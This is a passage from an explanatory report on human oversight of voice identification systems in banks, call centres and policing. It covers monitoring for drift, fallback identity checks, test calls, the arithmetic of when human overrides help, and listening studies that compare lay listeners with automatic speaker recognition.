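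A cruder rule did not work. Wei and colleagues held back 12% of the comparisons based on the reliability of the recordings, which they derived from length. The equal error rate on the rest was 3.86%, compared with 3.60% for the same single score without the rule. An organisation therefore cannot assume that sending its shortest recordings to staff will make the remaining decisions reliable.

If the software left 20% of calls undecided, a call centre with 2,000 calls a day would send 400 callers to a person. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of work a day, and nearly all the people waiting would be genuine customers. Nobody reviewed the undecided comparisons in the study, so it tested only the software, not the human review.

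A band based on the score also misses errors that the software makes with confidence. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, refer a recording to a person if it looks unfamiliar, whatever its score. They worked with detectors of fake speech, which a service can run alongside voice identification. Their monitor measures how far a recording's embedding *z* is from the genuine recordings in the training data, and separately how far it is from the fake ones:

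$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the group's average embedding and *Σ* describes how the group varies in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training recordings hardly differ. The monitor treats a recording as close to a group if its distance is at or below the 95th percentile of distances for that group's training recordings. If the recording is close to exactly one group, the detector decides. If it is close to both or neither, it goes to review.

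One detector accepted 59.43% of the fakes in an older test collection as genuine. With the monitor, only 0.15% were accepted without an alert. But the monitor raised an alert on 99.7% of all the recordings in that collection, so a person would have had to check almost all of them. Across the four detectors and three test collections in the main results, the alert rate was never below 17.9%. Prokeš and colleagues regard a high alert rate as a useful warning that the detector no longer suits the incoming recordings, and they note that an organisation can relax the 95% limit. They ran the monitor on stored recordings and have not yet tested it with human reviewers.

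### Checking identity by another route

A bank worker who doubts a match can ask for evidence that does not depend on the voice. They can call the customer back, send a code to a registered device or ask about recent activity on the account. These checks help only if an impostor is unlikely to be able to pass them. Calling back the number the caller is using proves little, so the bank should use a number it recorded well before the call. The checks take honest customers a few minutes, and those calling because their phone has been stolen may be unable to pass.

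Developers recommend a second check. Microsoft's *Use cases for Speaker Recognition* warns that its system was not designed to tell a synthetic or recorded voice from a live one, and that customers should not rely on it alone where security matters. AWS told companies to confirm a caller's identity by existing means, such as a one-time code, before enrolling the voice. This first check needs particular care because if an impostor passes it and enrols their own voice under the customer's name, every later match will be technically correct, and no test of the system's accuracy will reveal the fraud.

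NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for US government online services, are much stricter. They allow biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and require a non-biometric alternative for everyone. They also state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST limits biometrics in general partly because a false match rate does not account for active impersonation and because biometric characteristics are not secrets. An agency that follows the guidelines cannot count a voice match as proof of identity, however closely people supervise the system. The guidelines do not bind a private bank, but they give reason to doubt that a trained overseer is enough to make voice a safe way to log in.

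### Holding a payment or an arrest

Delay is most valuable before a payment or an arrest, because a wrong one is hard to undo. The overseer sees the caller's request as well as the match result, and can hold the request while someone checks it. The nature of the request should trigger the hold, because a convincing impostor will get a high match score. If a caller changes the phone number on an account and asks for a large payment an hour later, the bank has reason to be suspicious even after a perfect match. The bank should hold the change of number too, because otherwise its call to confirm the payment will reach the impostor.

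Similarly, NIST's general advice on managing identity risks suggests that an organisation which has accepted weaker evidence of identity could compensate with stricter auditing and review of payments. NIST gives this as an example of good practice, without figures on how much fraud such reviews prevent. Holding payments for review can be a heavy burden on honest customers. If one in 500 held payments is fraudulent, 499 genuine customers wait for every fraud that the holds could stop, and the delay may seriously harm a customer who is about to complete a house purchase.

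For the police, the equivalent is to treat a match as a lead. ICO's *How do we process biometric data fairly?* says that organisations should interpret a biometric system's decision only as an indicator of how confident they can be about someone's identity, not as an objective fact. Before an arrest, an investigator can look for evidence that the suspect was elsewhere or did not have the phone. The EU's two-person rule, where it applies, also works at this stage. Waiting protects an innocent suspect but can leave a victim in danger, so a police force should decide in advance when it will act on a match with little other evidence.

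### Noticing drift

Some faults don't show up in any single call. If a phone company changes how it compresses speech, for example, every score may fall a little. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) explains that recording conditions can shift the scores, and that a system which separates speakers very well can still make very poor decisions if its threshold is wrong. AWS supplied its service with a default threshold of 90. The ICO advises organisations not to assume that a default setting will perform best, and the same caution applies to a threshold that worked last year.

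An overseer can detect this drift by following the typical score of accepted callers and the share of genuine callers whom the system rejects. Suppose a call centre receives 2,000 genuine calls a day and normally rejects 3% of them, or 60. It counts a rejected caller as genuine once they have proved their identity in some other way. If the calls are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is

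$$\sqrt{2000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 7.6$$

An alarm set three standard deviations above the average sounds at 83 rejections. The next table shows how likely the alarm is to sound on a given day.

| True rejection rate | Expected rejections per day | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (normal) | 60 | 0.2% |
| 3.5% | 70 | 7% |
| 4% | 80 | 38% |
| 5% | 100 | 97% |

A channel fault that raises the rate to 5% will almost certainly set off the alarm on the first day. A rise to 3.5% would take about two weeks to notice on average, although it adds ten wrongly rejected callers every day. Weekly totals reveal small changes better. With 14,000 calls, the alarm would sound at 481 rejections, and a 3.5% rate would set it off in about two weeks out of three. Calls are not fully independent (a cold going round can affect many voices at once), so the centre should set the alarm level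 using the variation in its own past counts.

The overall count can also hide a fault that affects only some callers. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 callers use one mobile network, and their rejection rate rises from 3% to 12%. This adds nine rejections to the daily total, too few to trigger the alarm. A separate alarm for that network would sound at nine rejections a day. The overseer would probably notice the fault on the first day, because the expected number is now 12. But more alarms bring more false alarms, and with 20 groups of this size, the centre should expect a false alarm about every two weeks.

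Suppose that five impostors get through with cloned voices in one day. The system still rejects about 60 genuine callers, and no alarm sounds. If the centre also counted rejected callers who never prove their identity, the count would include failed attempts by less skilful attackers. Impostors who succeed one time in ten would fail about 45 times for every five successes. The count would not reveal an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt.

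A monitor that uses only inputs and scores cannot detect an error that leaves both looking normal, even with better statistics. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) demonstrates this limit with loan data. In one simulation, the true outcomes changed while the inputs stayed the same, and every monitoring measure kept exactly the same value. To find false matches, the overseer needs to know who was really speaking.

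### Planted calls and reports of fraud

The surest way to know whether the system identified a caller correctly is to make test calls in which the caller's identity is already known. A tester calls and claims to be a colleague who has agreed to take part, using either the tester's own voice or a clone of the colleague's. The system should reject the call. If the staff don't know which calls are tests, the exercise also shows whether they notice a false match and what they do about it. Test calls from enrolled colleagues who call as themselves can reveal false non-matches in the same way. The tests have little effect on honest customers beyond slightly longer queues.

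A few planted calls can expose a serious weakness, but confirming that errors are rare takes many more. If a system accepts 20% of cloned voices, 14 test calls have a 96% chance of finding at least one false match. After *n* independent tests without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence, so 300 calls without an error can't rule out a false match rate of 1%. NIST's standard for the biometrics it does permit is one false match in 10,000 comparisons between ordinary strangers, and supporting that figure would take about 30,000 tests without an error. An organisation can run that many comparisons on stored recordings, but these don't test the phone line or the staff.

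The ICO says that organisations should have processes to diagnose errors, record how they resolve them and check that the system is working as intended. Planted calls would be one way to make that check. NIST recommends tracking failed authentications, calls to the help desk, requests for redress, and fraud that users report or investigators confirm. It also suggests comparing the figures by region, age or sex. Fraud reports are the most useful of these for finding false matches, because they contain information that the voice system lacks. If several victims' accounts show a successful voice match shortly before the theft, the overseer has evidence of a fault that the number of rejected calls cannot show. This evidence arrives only after someone has lost money.

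### Stopping the system and falling back

Once an overseer has found a fault, they need the authority to act and a service that can run without the voice system. The EU's AI Act requires a stop control for high-risk systems, but a stop button is little use if pressing it shuts out every caller. At the call centre in the example, moving all 2,000 callers to security questions at an extra three minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time a day. A manager without those staff will be reluctant to stop the system on suspicion alone. It helps if the overseer can take smaller steps, such as switching off voice checks for one phone network, one type of payment or one customer's account.

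The fallback must also be secure. If it relies on questions whose answers criminals can buy, an attacker may deliberately fail the voice check, or cause enough trouble to have it suspended, to face the easier test. Companies can rehearse switching to the fallback with a small share of calls before they need it. AWS's customers had to switch permanently when Voice ID closed.

Software can impose some stops by itself. For the biometrics it allows, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has adequate protection against fakes. After 50 failures, or 100 with that protection, the system must disable the biometric check and offer another method if one is available. These limits stop repeated guessing on one account, but not an impostor who is accepted on the first attempt.

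The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group gives no figure for how reliably the operator must detect fake voices to avoid suspension of the whole system. An organisation can set its own threshold in advance, for instance by deciding to suspend voice checks if more than two of 50 planted clones get through in a month. Without one, the overseer has to argue for a costly shutdown during a crisis, against opposition from the people who run the service.

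The group wants intervention to be immediate, but the published times cover only parts of the process: up to three seconds for a NICE result, 5 to 10 seconds of speech for a new AWS evaluation, and about six seconds for a spoken task. For a system-wide fault, the relevant time runs from the first wrong decision to the last, including the hours or weeks before anyone notices. An organisation could measure this time by sending test calls through a deliberately degraded line and recording when staff notice the problem and when they stop the automatic decisions.

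### Reversing decisions and telling people

Stopping the system does not correct the decisions it has already made. On the day of the channel fault in the example, the centre rejected about 100 genuine callers instead of the usual 60. It cannot tell which 40 or so the fault affected, so it has to contact all 100. After a fault that produced false matches, it would have to review the calls it accepted, rescore any stored recordings with the repaired system and look for unusual payments.

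People also need a way to report errors that the organisation has missed. NIST requires a complaints process that is easy to find, with staff who review the evidence impartially and can override the output of any algorithm that helps handle complaints. The organisation must also use what it learns from complaints to improve the system. The ICO says only that safeguards might include a way for people to challenge an outcome they think is wrong.

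Whenever a voice match leads to a payment or a change to the account, the bank can send a message to the customer's existing phone number or address. A customer who didn't make the call then learns that an impostor has used their name, and if they read the message in time, they can alert the bank before it releases a held payment. But customers also get these messages after their own calls, so they may learn to ignore them.

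## When a human check reduces errors: the arithmetic

An overseer who can override a voice identification system will correct some of its errors and spoil some of its right answers. The check makes decisions more accurate only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers. A good system is usually right, so the overseer has many more chances to spoil an answer than to correct one.

### The override condition

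Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that the overseer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after the check is

$$e' = e - ec + (1-e)w$$

This is lower than *e* only if

$$ec > (1-e)w, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If the system errs 13% of the time, as one did in a listening test described in the next section, the overseer must be more than 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to reduce errors. If the system errs 1% of the time, the overseer must be more than 99 times as likely. For example, an overseer who corrects 80% of that second system's errors but also changes 1% of its right answers would, on average, fix 8 errors and introduce 9.9 in 1,000 decisions, leaving slightly more errors than if there were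 no overseer.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that overrule a majority vote. It calculates the gain in accuracy by taking the share of overrides that are right, subtracting the share that replace a right answer, and multiplying the result by the share of decisions overridden. In a yes-or-no decision such as a voice match, every override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one, so accuracy improves only if more than half of the overrides are right. An organisation that later learns who was speaking can check this from the overrides alone.

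Medical studies show how easily a skilled person can fail the condition. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, compiled seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was simulated in five of the studies and real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal ones. The values in this table follow from their counts:

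| Study | AI's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*w*) | *c*/*w* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Spinal X-ray | 22% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Gut bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 19% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
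| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

The clinicians improved on the AI in only three of the seven studies. The knee specialists corrected two-thirds of its errors but changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. In the colorectal study, the doctors corrected a smaller share of the errors but raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, because they rarely changed a right answer. The clinicians' unaided diagnoses were more accurate than the AI's in all three studies where they improved on it, and less accurate in the other four.

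The loss can be larger when people are weak at the task. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants advised by a highly accurate model were right 76% of the time, but would have been right about 89% of the time if they had always followed its advice. They rejected correct advice in at least 13 of every 100 judgments, and in more if they also corrected any of the model's errors. Information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not prevent this.

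### Searching a list of voices

The override condition is easier to meet in a one-to-many search, where most alerts can be wrong. Suppose a bank compares each of 10,000 calls with the voices of 1,000 known fraudsters, and ten of the callers are on the list. The system detects 90% of listed callers, so it finds nine. It wrongly matches two different speakers in 0.01% of comparisons, but each of the other 9,990 callers goes through 1,000 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, each of these callers has a 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5%, chance of triggering a false alert, and the bank gets about 951 false alerts.

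A reviewer now listens to every alert, rejects 80% of the false ones and confirms 90% of the true ones. Each further reviewer is equally accurate, checks the alerts the previous one confirmed, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Alerts confirmed by | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 9 | 951 | 1% |
| One reviewer | 8.1 | 190 | 4% |
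| Two reviewers | 7.3 | 38 | 16% |
| Three reviewers | 6.6 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Four reviewers | 5.9 | 1.5 | 80% |

Each confirmation multiplies the odds that an alert is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, a likelihood ratio like those in forensic reports. The odds start at about 1 to 106, so four reviewers must confirm each alert before most of those remaining are true. By then, the reviewers have wrongly dismissed a third of the fraudsters the system found. After two confirmations, which the EU's two-person rule requires for some searches, about five in six of the remaining names would still be wrong.

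Almost any reviewer reduces the number of errors among these alerts, because 99% of the alerts are false. Even someone who rejected every alert without listening would be right 99% of the time, though they would never catch a fraudster. By contrast, only one of the 9,040 calls without an alert is an error, so to reduce errors there, a reviewer would have to be more than 9,039 times as likely to change the wrong answer as a right one. The bank should not have people listen to those calls to find the one missed fraudster.

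The assumed false alert rate is realistic. In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) ran such searches on recordings of celebrity interviews, with thresholds set to miss 5% of the listed speakers. The weakest of their three models raised false alerts for 2.4% of unlisted speakers when the list held 50 voices and for 16.1% when it held 500. If the comparisons had been independent and the threshold fixed, the rate with 500 voices would have been about 22%, so the simple formula may overstate how fast false alerts grow. A stronger model had a rate of 3.7% with 1,210 voices.

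Before hiring reviewers, the bank should check what a stricter threshold can do. When Peri and colleagues set the weakest model's threshold so that only 0.5% of unlisted speakers triggered false alerts, the model missed 21.1% of the speakers on the 500-voice list. The stricter threshold removed 97% of the false alerts and 17% of the true ones that the lenient setting produced. In the invented example, two independent reviewers remove 96% of the false alerts and 19% of the true ones, and they have to listen to more than a thousand recordings.

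### Why reviewers have to be independent

The second reviewer in the example cuts the false alerts from 190 to 38 only by rejecting 80% of the alerts that the first reviewer wrongly accepted. A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first would leave all 190 in place.

Two people can make the same mistake without communicating, because some comparisons are hard for everyone. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) found that 72 examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of comparisons between prints from the same finger. If errors were independent, a second examiner would repeat 8.8% of those mistakes. The researchers estimated that a second examiner would repeat 19% of them, even without knowing the first examiner's decision.

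If voice reviewers shared errors to the same degree, the second would confirm about 44% of the false alerts the first had confirmed, instead of 20%, leaving about 83 false alerts. This is a rough guide, because the fingerprint figures are for missed matches, not false ones. The initial test also produced six false matches, and no second examiner repeated any of them, but six cases are too few to show that such errors are independent.

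Showing the second reviewer the first verdict creates another source of dependence between the two reviews. If the second reviewer copies the verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, about 114 false alerts remain, three times as many as with full independence. The bank's records show two confirmations in either case.

Experience in other fields suggests that seeing an earlier verdict can affect a checker's decision a little or a lot. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms were examined by two readers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending for the first time, the second agreed in 69.8% of cases without seeing that decision and in 74.7% when able to see it. There was no clear difference between the two procedures in the number of cancers found. Most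 screening centres used only one of the procedures, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

The effect looks larger in forensic work on firearms. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite a European study of casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. Knowing it made the most difference when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study could not show that the extra disagreements exposed errors. Still, the first conclusion is easy to hide: the English screening software displays "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

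A reviewer who sees the voice system's answer before listening can also lose independence from it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 stored judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake videos but no voice comparisons. It was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

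In those datasets, people who received advice usually trusted the AI too little. When it contradicted them and was right, they changed their minds only 34% of the time. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of such disagreements, but they rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Using tiebreakers gave better results overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, but it could have given worse results if the AI had often been wrong.

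### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Independent reviewers can still make decisions worse if they are poor judges. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024) cites a fingerprint test in which experts missed 15% of matches when working alone but 4% when decisions were made by majority vote in groups of three. Their false match rate fell from 2.8% to zero. When novices voted in threes, their false match rate rose from 60% to 71%. A majority vote amplifies the more common answer, so it helps only when most voters tend to be right.

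The same reasoning gives a minimum standard for the tiebreaker procedure. Let *a* be the system's accuracy and *p* the accuracy of each of two people, with all three judging independently. The final answer is right whenever at least two of them are, which has the probability

$$A = 2ap + (1-2a)p^2$$

Adding two human checkers to a system that is 87% accurate improves accuracy only if each person is right more than about 72% of the time. Two people who are each right 70% of the time would lower accuracy slightly, while two who are each right 80% of the time would raise it to about 92%.

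Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested how close in accuracy a person and a machine need to be for combining their face identifications to help. They used answers from 73 people: 27 forensic face examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained attendees at a professional meeting on face identification. Each person saw 84 pairs of photographs for 30 seconds a pair and rated on a five-point scale how sure they were that both photographs showed the same person. A neural network gave each pair a similarity score. The researchers put both sets of scores on the same scale and averaged each person's rating with the machine's.

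The measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random same-person pair is rated more likely to be the same person than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1. The machine's AUC was 0.947. The closer a person's AUC was to the machine's, the more combining their judgments improved on the more accurate of the two, with a correlation of −0.90 between the accuracy gap and the benefit. People less accurate than the machine could still help if their AUC was no more than 0.092 below its AUC, or at least about 0.855.

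The researchers then compared a policy of including everyone with one that averaged only people inside this zone and otherwise used the machine's answer alone. They repeated the analysis with 184 people, 20 harder pairs of photographs and a different machine.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone (AUC) | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone combined with the machine, average | 0.962 | 0.944 |
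| Only selected people combined, average | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest gap at which people still helped | 0.092 | 0.188 |

In the first test, including everyone improved accuracy on average, but 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the machine alone, and the worst scored 0.874. In the second, including everyone brought the average below the machine's score. Selecting people was better in both tests, but Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same answers they used to measure the benefit, so they probably overestimated it.

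A simple model explains why both the gap and independence matter. Suppose each partner's rating is a signal plus random noise, and the noise is equally large for both. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> measure how far apart each partner's average ratings are for same-person and different-person pairs, in units of that noise. If the correlation between the two partners' noise is *ρ*, averaging their ratings gives a separation of

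$$D = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

With independent noise (*ρ* = 0), the average beats the better partner if the weaker one's separation is more than about 41% of the stronger one's. With a correlation of 0.5, the weaker partner needs more than about 73%. If the noise is identical (*ρ* = 1), the average cannot beat the better partner. A weak reviewer can therefore be useful if their mistakes differ from the machine's. Even a strong reviewer adds little if they find the same pairs confusing as the machine does.

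Phillips and colleagues tested faces, not voices, and the largest useful gap was twice as large in one test as in the other, so an organisation cannot apply either figure to telephone recordings. It would have to measure the accuracy of its own reviewers and how often they share the system's mistakes. The procedure also differed from ordinary oversight, because nobody overruled the machine and a formula gave the human and machine opinions equal weight in every comparison. An overseer with the final say may give the system's score too much weight in one call and ignore it in the next.

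### When some errors cost more

Counting every error equally can make a useful overseer look harmful. In a hypothetical example, a bank's voice system accepts 1,000 callers, ten of them impostors. An overseer stops six of the impostors but also turns away 30 genuine customers. Errors rise from 10 to 34, and accuracy falls from 99% to 96.6%. But with the costs assumed in the previous section, £500 for a false match and £20 for a false non-match, the cost of the errors falls from £5,000 to £2,600. Reviewing every call at £2 each adds £2,000, so the bank still saves £400.

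Let *c<sub>m</sub>* be the cost of a false match and *c<sub>n</sub>* that of a false non-match, as before. For accepted callers, the override condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e} \cdot \frac{c_n}{c_m}$$

if the review itself is free. At a 1% error rate, the required ratio falls from 99 to about 4 because a false match costs 25 times as much as a false non-match. The overseer in the example has a ratio of nearly 20. If the same person reviewed rejected callers, the cost ratio would be reversed, and letting in one impostor would cancel the benefit of helping 25 genuine customers.

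Breast screening involves the same trade-off. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader of 99,013 mammograms recalled 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of them had cancer. The other 530 had unnecessary tests, so total errors rose by 448. Leaving aside the cost of the reading, the second reader was worth having if missing a cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. A second reader in this system can add a recall, which reduces missed cancers, whereas a second reviewer under the two-person rule can only block a match, which reduces false matches.

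A bank searching for fraudsters may therefore be worse off with a reviewer than without one, even if the reviewer makes far fewer errors than the system. In the list example, the first reviewer removes 761 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. If missing a known fraudster costs more than about 845 times as much as acting on a false alert, this reviewer does more harm than good. The cost of acting on a false alert depends on whether the bank asks another security question or freezes the account.

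Published error rates do not show how much harm each kind of error does. *a-DCF* (2024), which proposes a measure for voice systems that face fake speech, notes that accepting a fraudster's fake may have worse consequences than wrongly accepting someone who was not trying to deceive the system. Its experiments still treat both errors as equally serious. An organisation that judged its overseers the same way could undervalue those who are good at stopping fraud.

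### Measuring an overseer

The formulas do not give the values of *c* and *w* for people who check voices. In the seven medical studies, *c* ranged from 29% to 86%, so there is no sensible default. The values may also change with the system. A reviewer who hears a hundred false alerts for every true one may start to reject them all. One who works with a very accurate system may stop checking its answers, a form of the automation bias examined in a later section. Improving the system could then reduce *c* even as it raises the required ratio.

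Overrides can also help in some situations even if they don't help on average. A system that errs in 1% of all calls might err in 25% of those on a poor line. For those calls, the overseer needs to be only three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so an organisation could allow overrides on poor lines and forbid them elsewhere.

Testing whether an overseer meets the condition takes many recordings of known speakers. If the system errs 1% of the time and the overseer corrects 80% of its errors, *w* has to stay below about 0.8%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would require the overseer to review about 370 of the system's right answers without changing any to a wrong one.

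## Listening tests that compare people with automatic systems

An overseer who checks a match by ear has to be able to tell voices apart. Researchers test this by playing people pairs of recordings and asking whether one person or two spoke. They then compare the answers with those of a voice identification system run on the same pairs. The listeners in the tests below did not see the system's answer. Most were members of the public without training in comparing voices, and they had never heard the speakers before. Call-centre workers usually lack this training too, and don't know the speakers.

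### A test under the conditions of a real case

In the first part of the project *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) made pairs of recordings that imitated those from a real forensic case. One recording in each pair resembled a compressed landline call with people talking in the background, and the other resembled an interview in an echoing room with noisy ventilation. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds, and all the speakers were Australian men. The same man spoke on both recordings in 31 pairs, and two different men spoke in the other 30.

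The listeners took part online and could replay the recordings. The researchers recruited only people with a university degree, because they wanted to know how a judge might perform. Listeners wrote how many times more likely the voices' properties were if one man had spoken than if two had, or the reverse. This number is a likelihood ratio, so the researchers could calculate a Cllr for each person.

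The system had a Cllr of 0.42 (lower is better), and the best of the 169 listeners had 0.51. Most listeners scored 1 or more, which is no better than always giving an uninformative answer.

| Listeners | Number | Cllr of 1 or more | Leaned towards "different speakers", compared with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 53 | 30 | 48 |
| North American | 61 | 33 | 57 |
| Spanish-language | 55 | 41 | 50 |

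These figures make the listeners look worse at hearing differences than they were, because Cllr also depends on how strongly people state their opinions. One listener always answered 2, in one direction or the other, and had a Cllr of 0.93. Another almost always answered 100 and had a Cllr of 2.29. The formula for Cllr implies that both were wrong about a third of the time.

An overseer who can only accept or reject a match never states a ratio, so plain accuracy is the more relevant measure. The system judged about 87% of the pairs correctly, more than any listener did. Under the tiebreaker procedure in the previous section, adding two independent people who are each right two-thirds of the time would lower accuracy to about 83%.

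The listeners were also poor judges of their own ability. Before the test, most Australians overestimated the share of pairs they would get right, some by a wide margin, while the other two groups erred in both directions. After doing the task without any feedback, 26 of the 53 Australians lowered their rating of their general ability, and only two raised it. One participant in a variant of the test predicted a score of 80% and wrote afterwards that 15% or lower would have been a better guess, but had scored 72%. An employer therefore cannot choose overseers by asking them how good they are with voices.

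Basu and colleagues concede that many online participants probably tried less hard than a judge would, but they expect few judges to do better than the best listeners. That seems reasonable for judges, who get no training in this task, but it applies less to bank staff, who could practise on recordings of known speakers and learn from their mistakes.

Two of the researchers have declared commercial interests. Geoffrey Stewart Morrison directs a company that charges for forensic voice comparison and for testimony about how well laypeople identify speakers, and Philip Weber has worked for it as a contractor. The system they tested also came from their laboratory. They have published the recordings so that others can repeat the test, and researchers in York found that a different system also outperformed listeners.

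### Why listeners hear two people

The researchers first suspected that the poor and mismatched recordings made the same man sound like different speakers. In the project's second part, Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) warned one new group of listeners about this effect and gave others clean versions of the same speech. Listeners still leaned towards answering "different speakers" in both cases and, if anything, did so more with the clean recordings.

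Clean sound made people more accurate, but it helped the system more. On 58 pairs, the system's Cllr, for which lower is better, fell from 0.40 to 0.10. The best Australian listener reached 0.23 and the best North American 0.42. One Australian made only two errors, compared with the system's one.

The researchers cite further evidence of this tendency from experiments in which Lavan and colleagues asked people to sort 30 short, clean clips by speaker. Each set contained only two speakers, but the median number of groups listeners made ranged from 4 to 14, depending on the speakers. People seem to mistake the ordinary variation in a stranger's voice for a change of speaker.

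The much larger *VIPBench* (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 English-speaking listeners. When two recordings came from the same person, listeners said so 69% of the time on average. The researchers set no requirements for headphones or speakers, and the ten most active listeners made 30% of the judgments, so the figure is only a rough guide to how attentive staff would perform.

An overseer who mistook one speaker for two equally often would reject 31% of genuine matches. Even if they caught every impostor, they would be at most about 3.2 times as likely to change a wrong match as a right one. The previous section's bank example requires a ratio of about 4, so this overseer would do more harm than good there. Where the EU's two-person rule applies, two such reviewers working independently would both confirm only about 48% of true matches.

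When voices are very alike, listeners can make the opposite error and mistake two speakers for one. In *Challenges for Auditory and Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Kudera, Nodi and Roegner (2025) tested lay listeners on highly similar voices and found them more accurate on same-speaker pairs than on different-speaker pairs. The automatic system was more accurate than the listeners on both. A system's false matches are likely to include many people who sound alike, so a reviewer's success at telling randomly chosen strangers apart may overstate how many of those false matches they would catch.

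### Groups that discuss what they hear

Juries and review panels can pool their impressions, so Bali and colleagues tested 23 groups of Australians over video calls. Each group was meant to have 12 members, but only one did, and the smallest had 5. The groups heard 12 of the pairs from the first test. Members first answered alone, then discussed the recordings until they reached an answer everyone could accept. They were not allowed to average their answers or take a majority vote.

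The system had a Cllr of 0.60. Five groups scored lower and 18 scored higher, and the median group scored 0.68. The choice of pairs put the system at a disadvantage. The researchers included an unusually large share of the pairs on which it had done badly, so as to cover the full range of its likelihood ratios evenly. With random selections of 12 pairs, its Cllr was typically 0.41. Only one group scored lower than that, at 0.38, but the groups might also have scored differently on other pairs.

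By plain error rate, the groups did about as well as the system. If an answer of 1 counts as an error, two groups made fewer errors than the system, eight made equally many and 13 made more. If such answers are left out, eight did better, five did equally well and ten did worse. With so few recordings, one mistake changes the error rate by about eight percentage points, so a group could beat the system with one lucky answer.

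The groups were more accurate than their members had been alone and, to the researchers' surprise, more accurate than the average of the members' separate answers. This is compatible with hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second, because everyone answered separately before the discussion. A bank could also have reviewers answer separately and then discuss its most serious cases, but this would be too slow for routine calls, since a session took up to an hour and three-quarters for 12 pairs and a practice round.

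### Short, clean recordings

People have done better than software in some tests with very short clips. In *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines* (2020), Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan tested 30 listeners aged 17 to 21 on clips of about three seconds from 40 American women. The women recorded the clips in a soundproofed booth while reading sentences aloud or talking on the phone to a friend or relative.

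When both clips were of read speech, the 24 native English-speaking listeners had an equal error rate of 7.0%, about half the system's 14.4%. When both were of conversation, the listeners' rate was 15.1% and the system's was 19.9%. The native listeners' advantage disappeared when one clip was read and the other conversational, with rates of 20.7% for the listeners and 21.8% for the system. An overseer who compares a caller's relaxed speech with a recited passphrase faces this harder task.

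The system in this test was weak by current standards. Its network was trained on telephone speech at 8,000 samples per second, so the researchers reduced the clips to that rate before the software analysed them. The newer systems that Shangguan and colleagues tested had a far lower average error rate with three seconds of VoxCeleb speech. The two tests used different recordings, so their error rates are not directly comparable, but the difference is reason to doubt that listeners would still do better than automatic systems.

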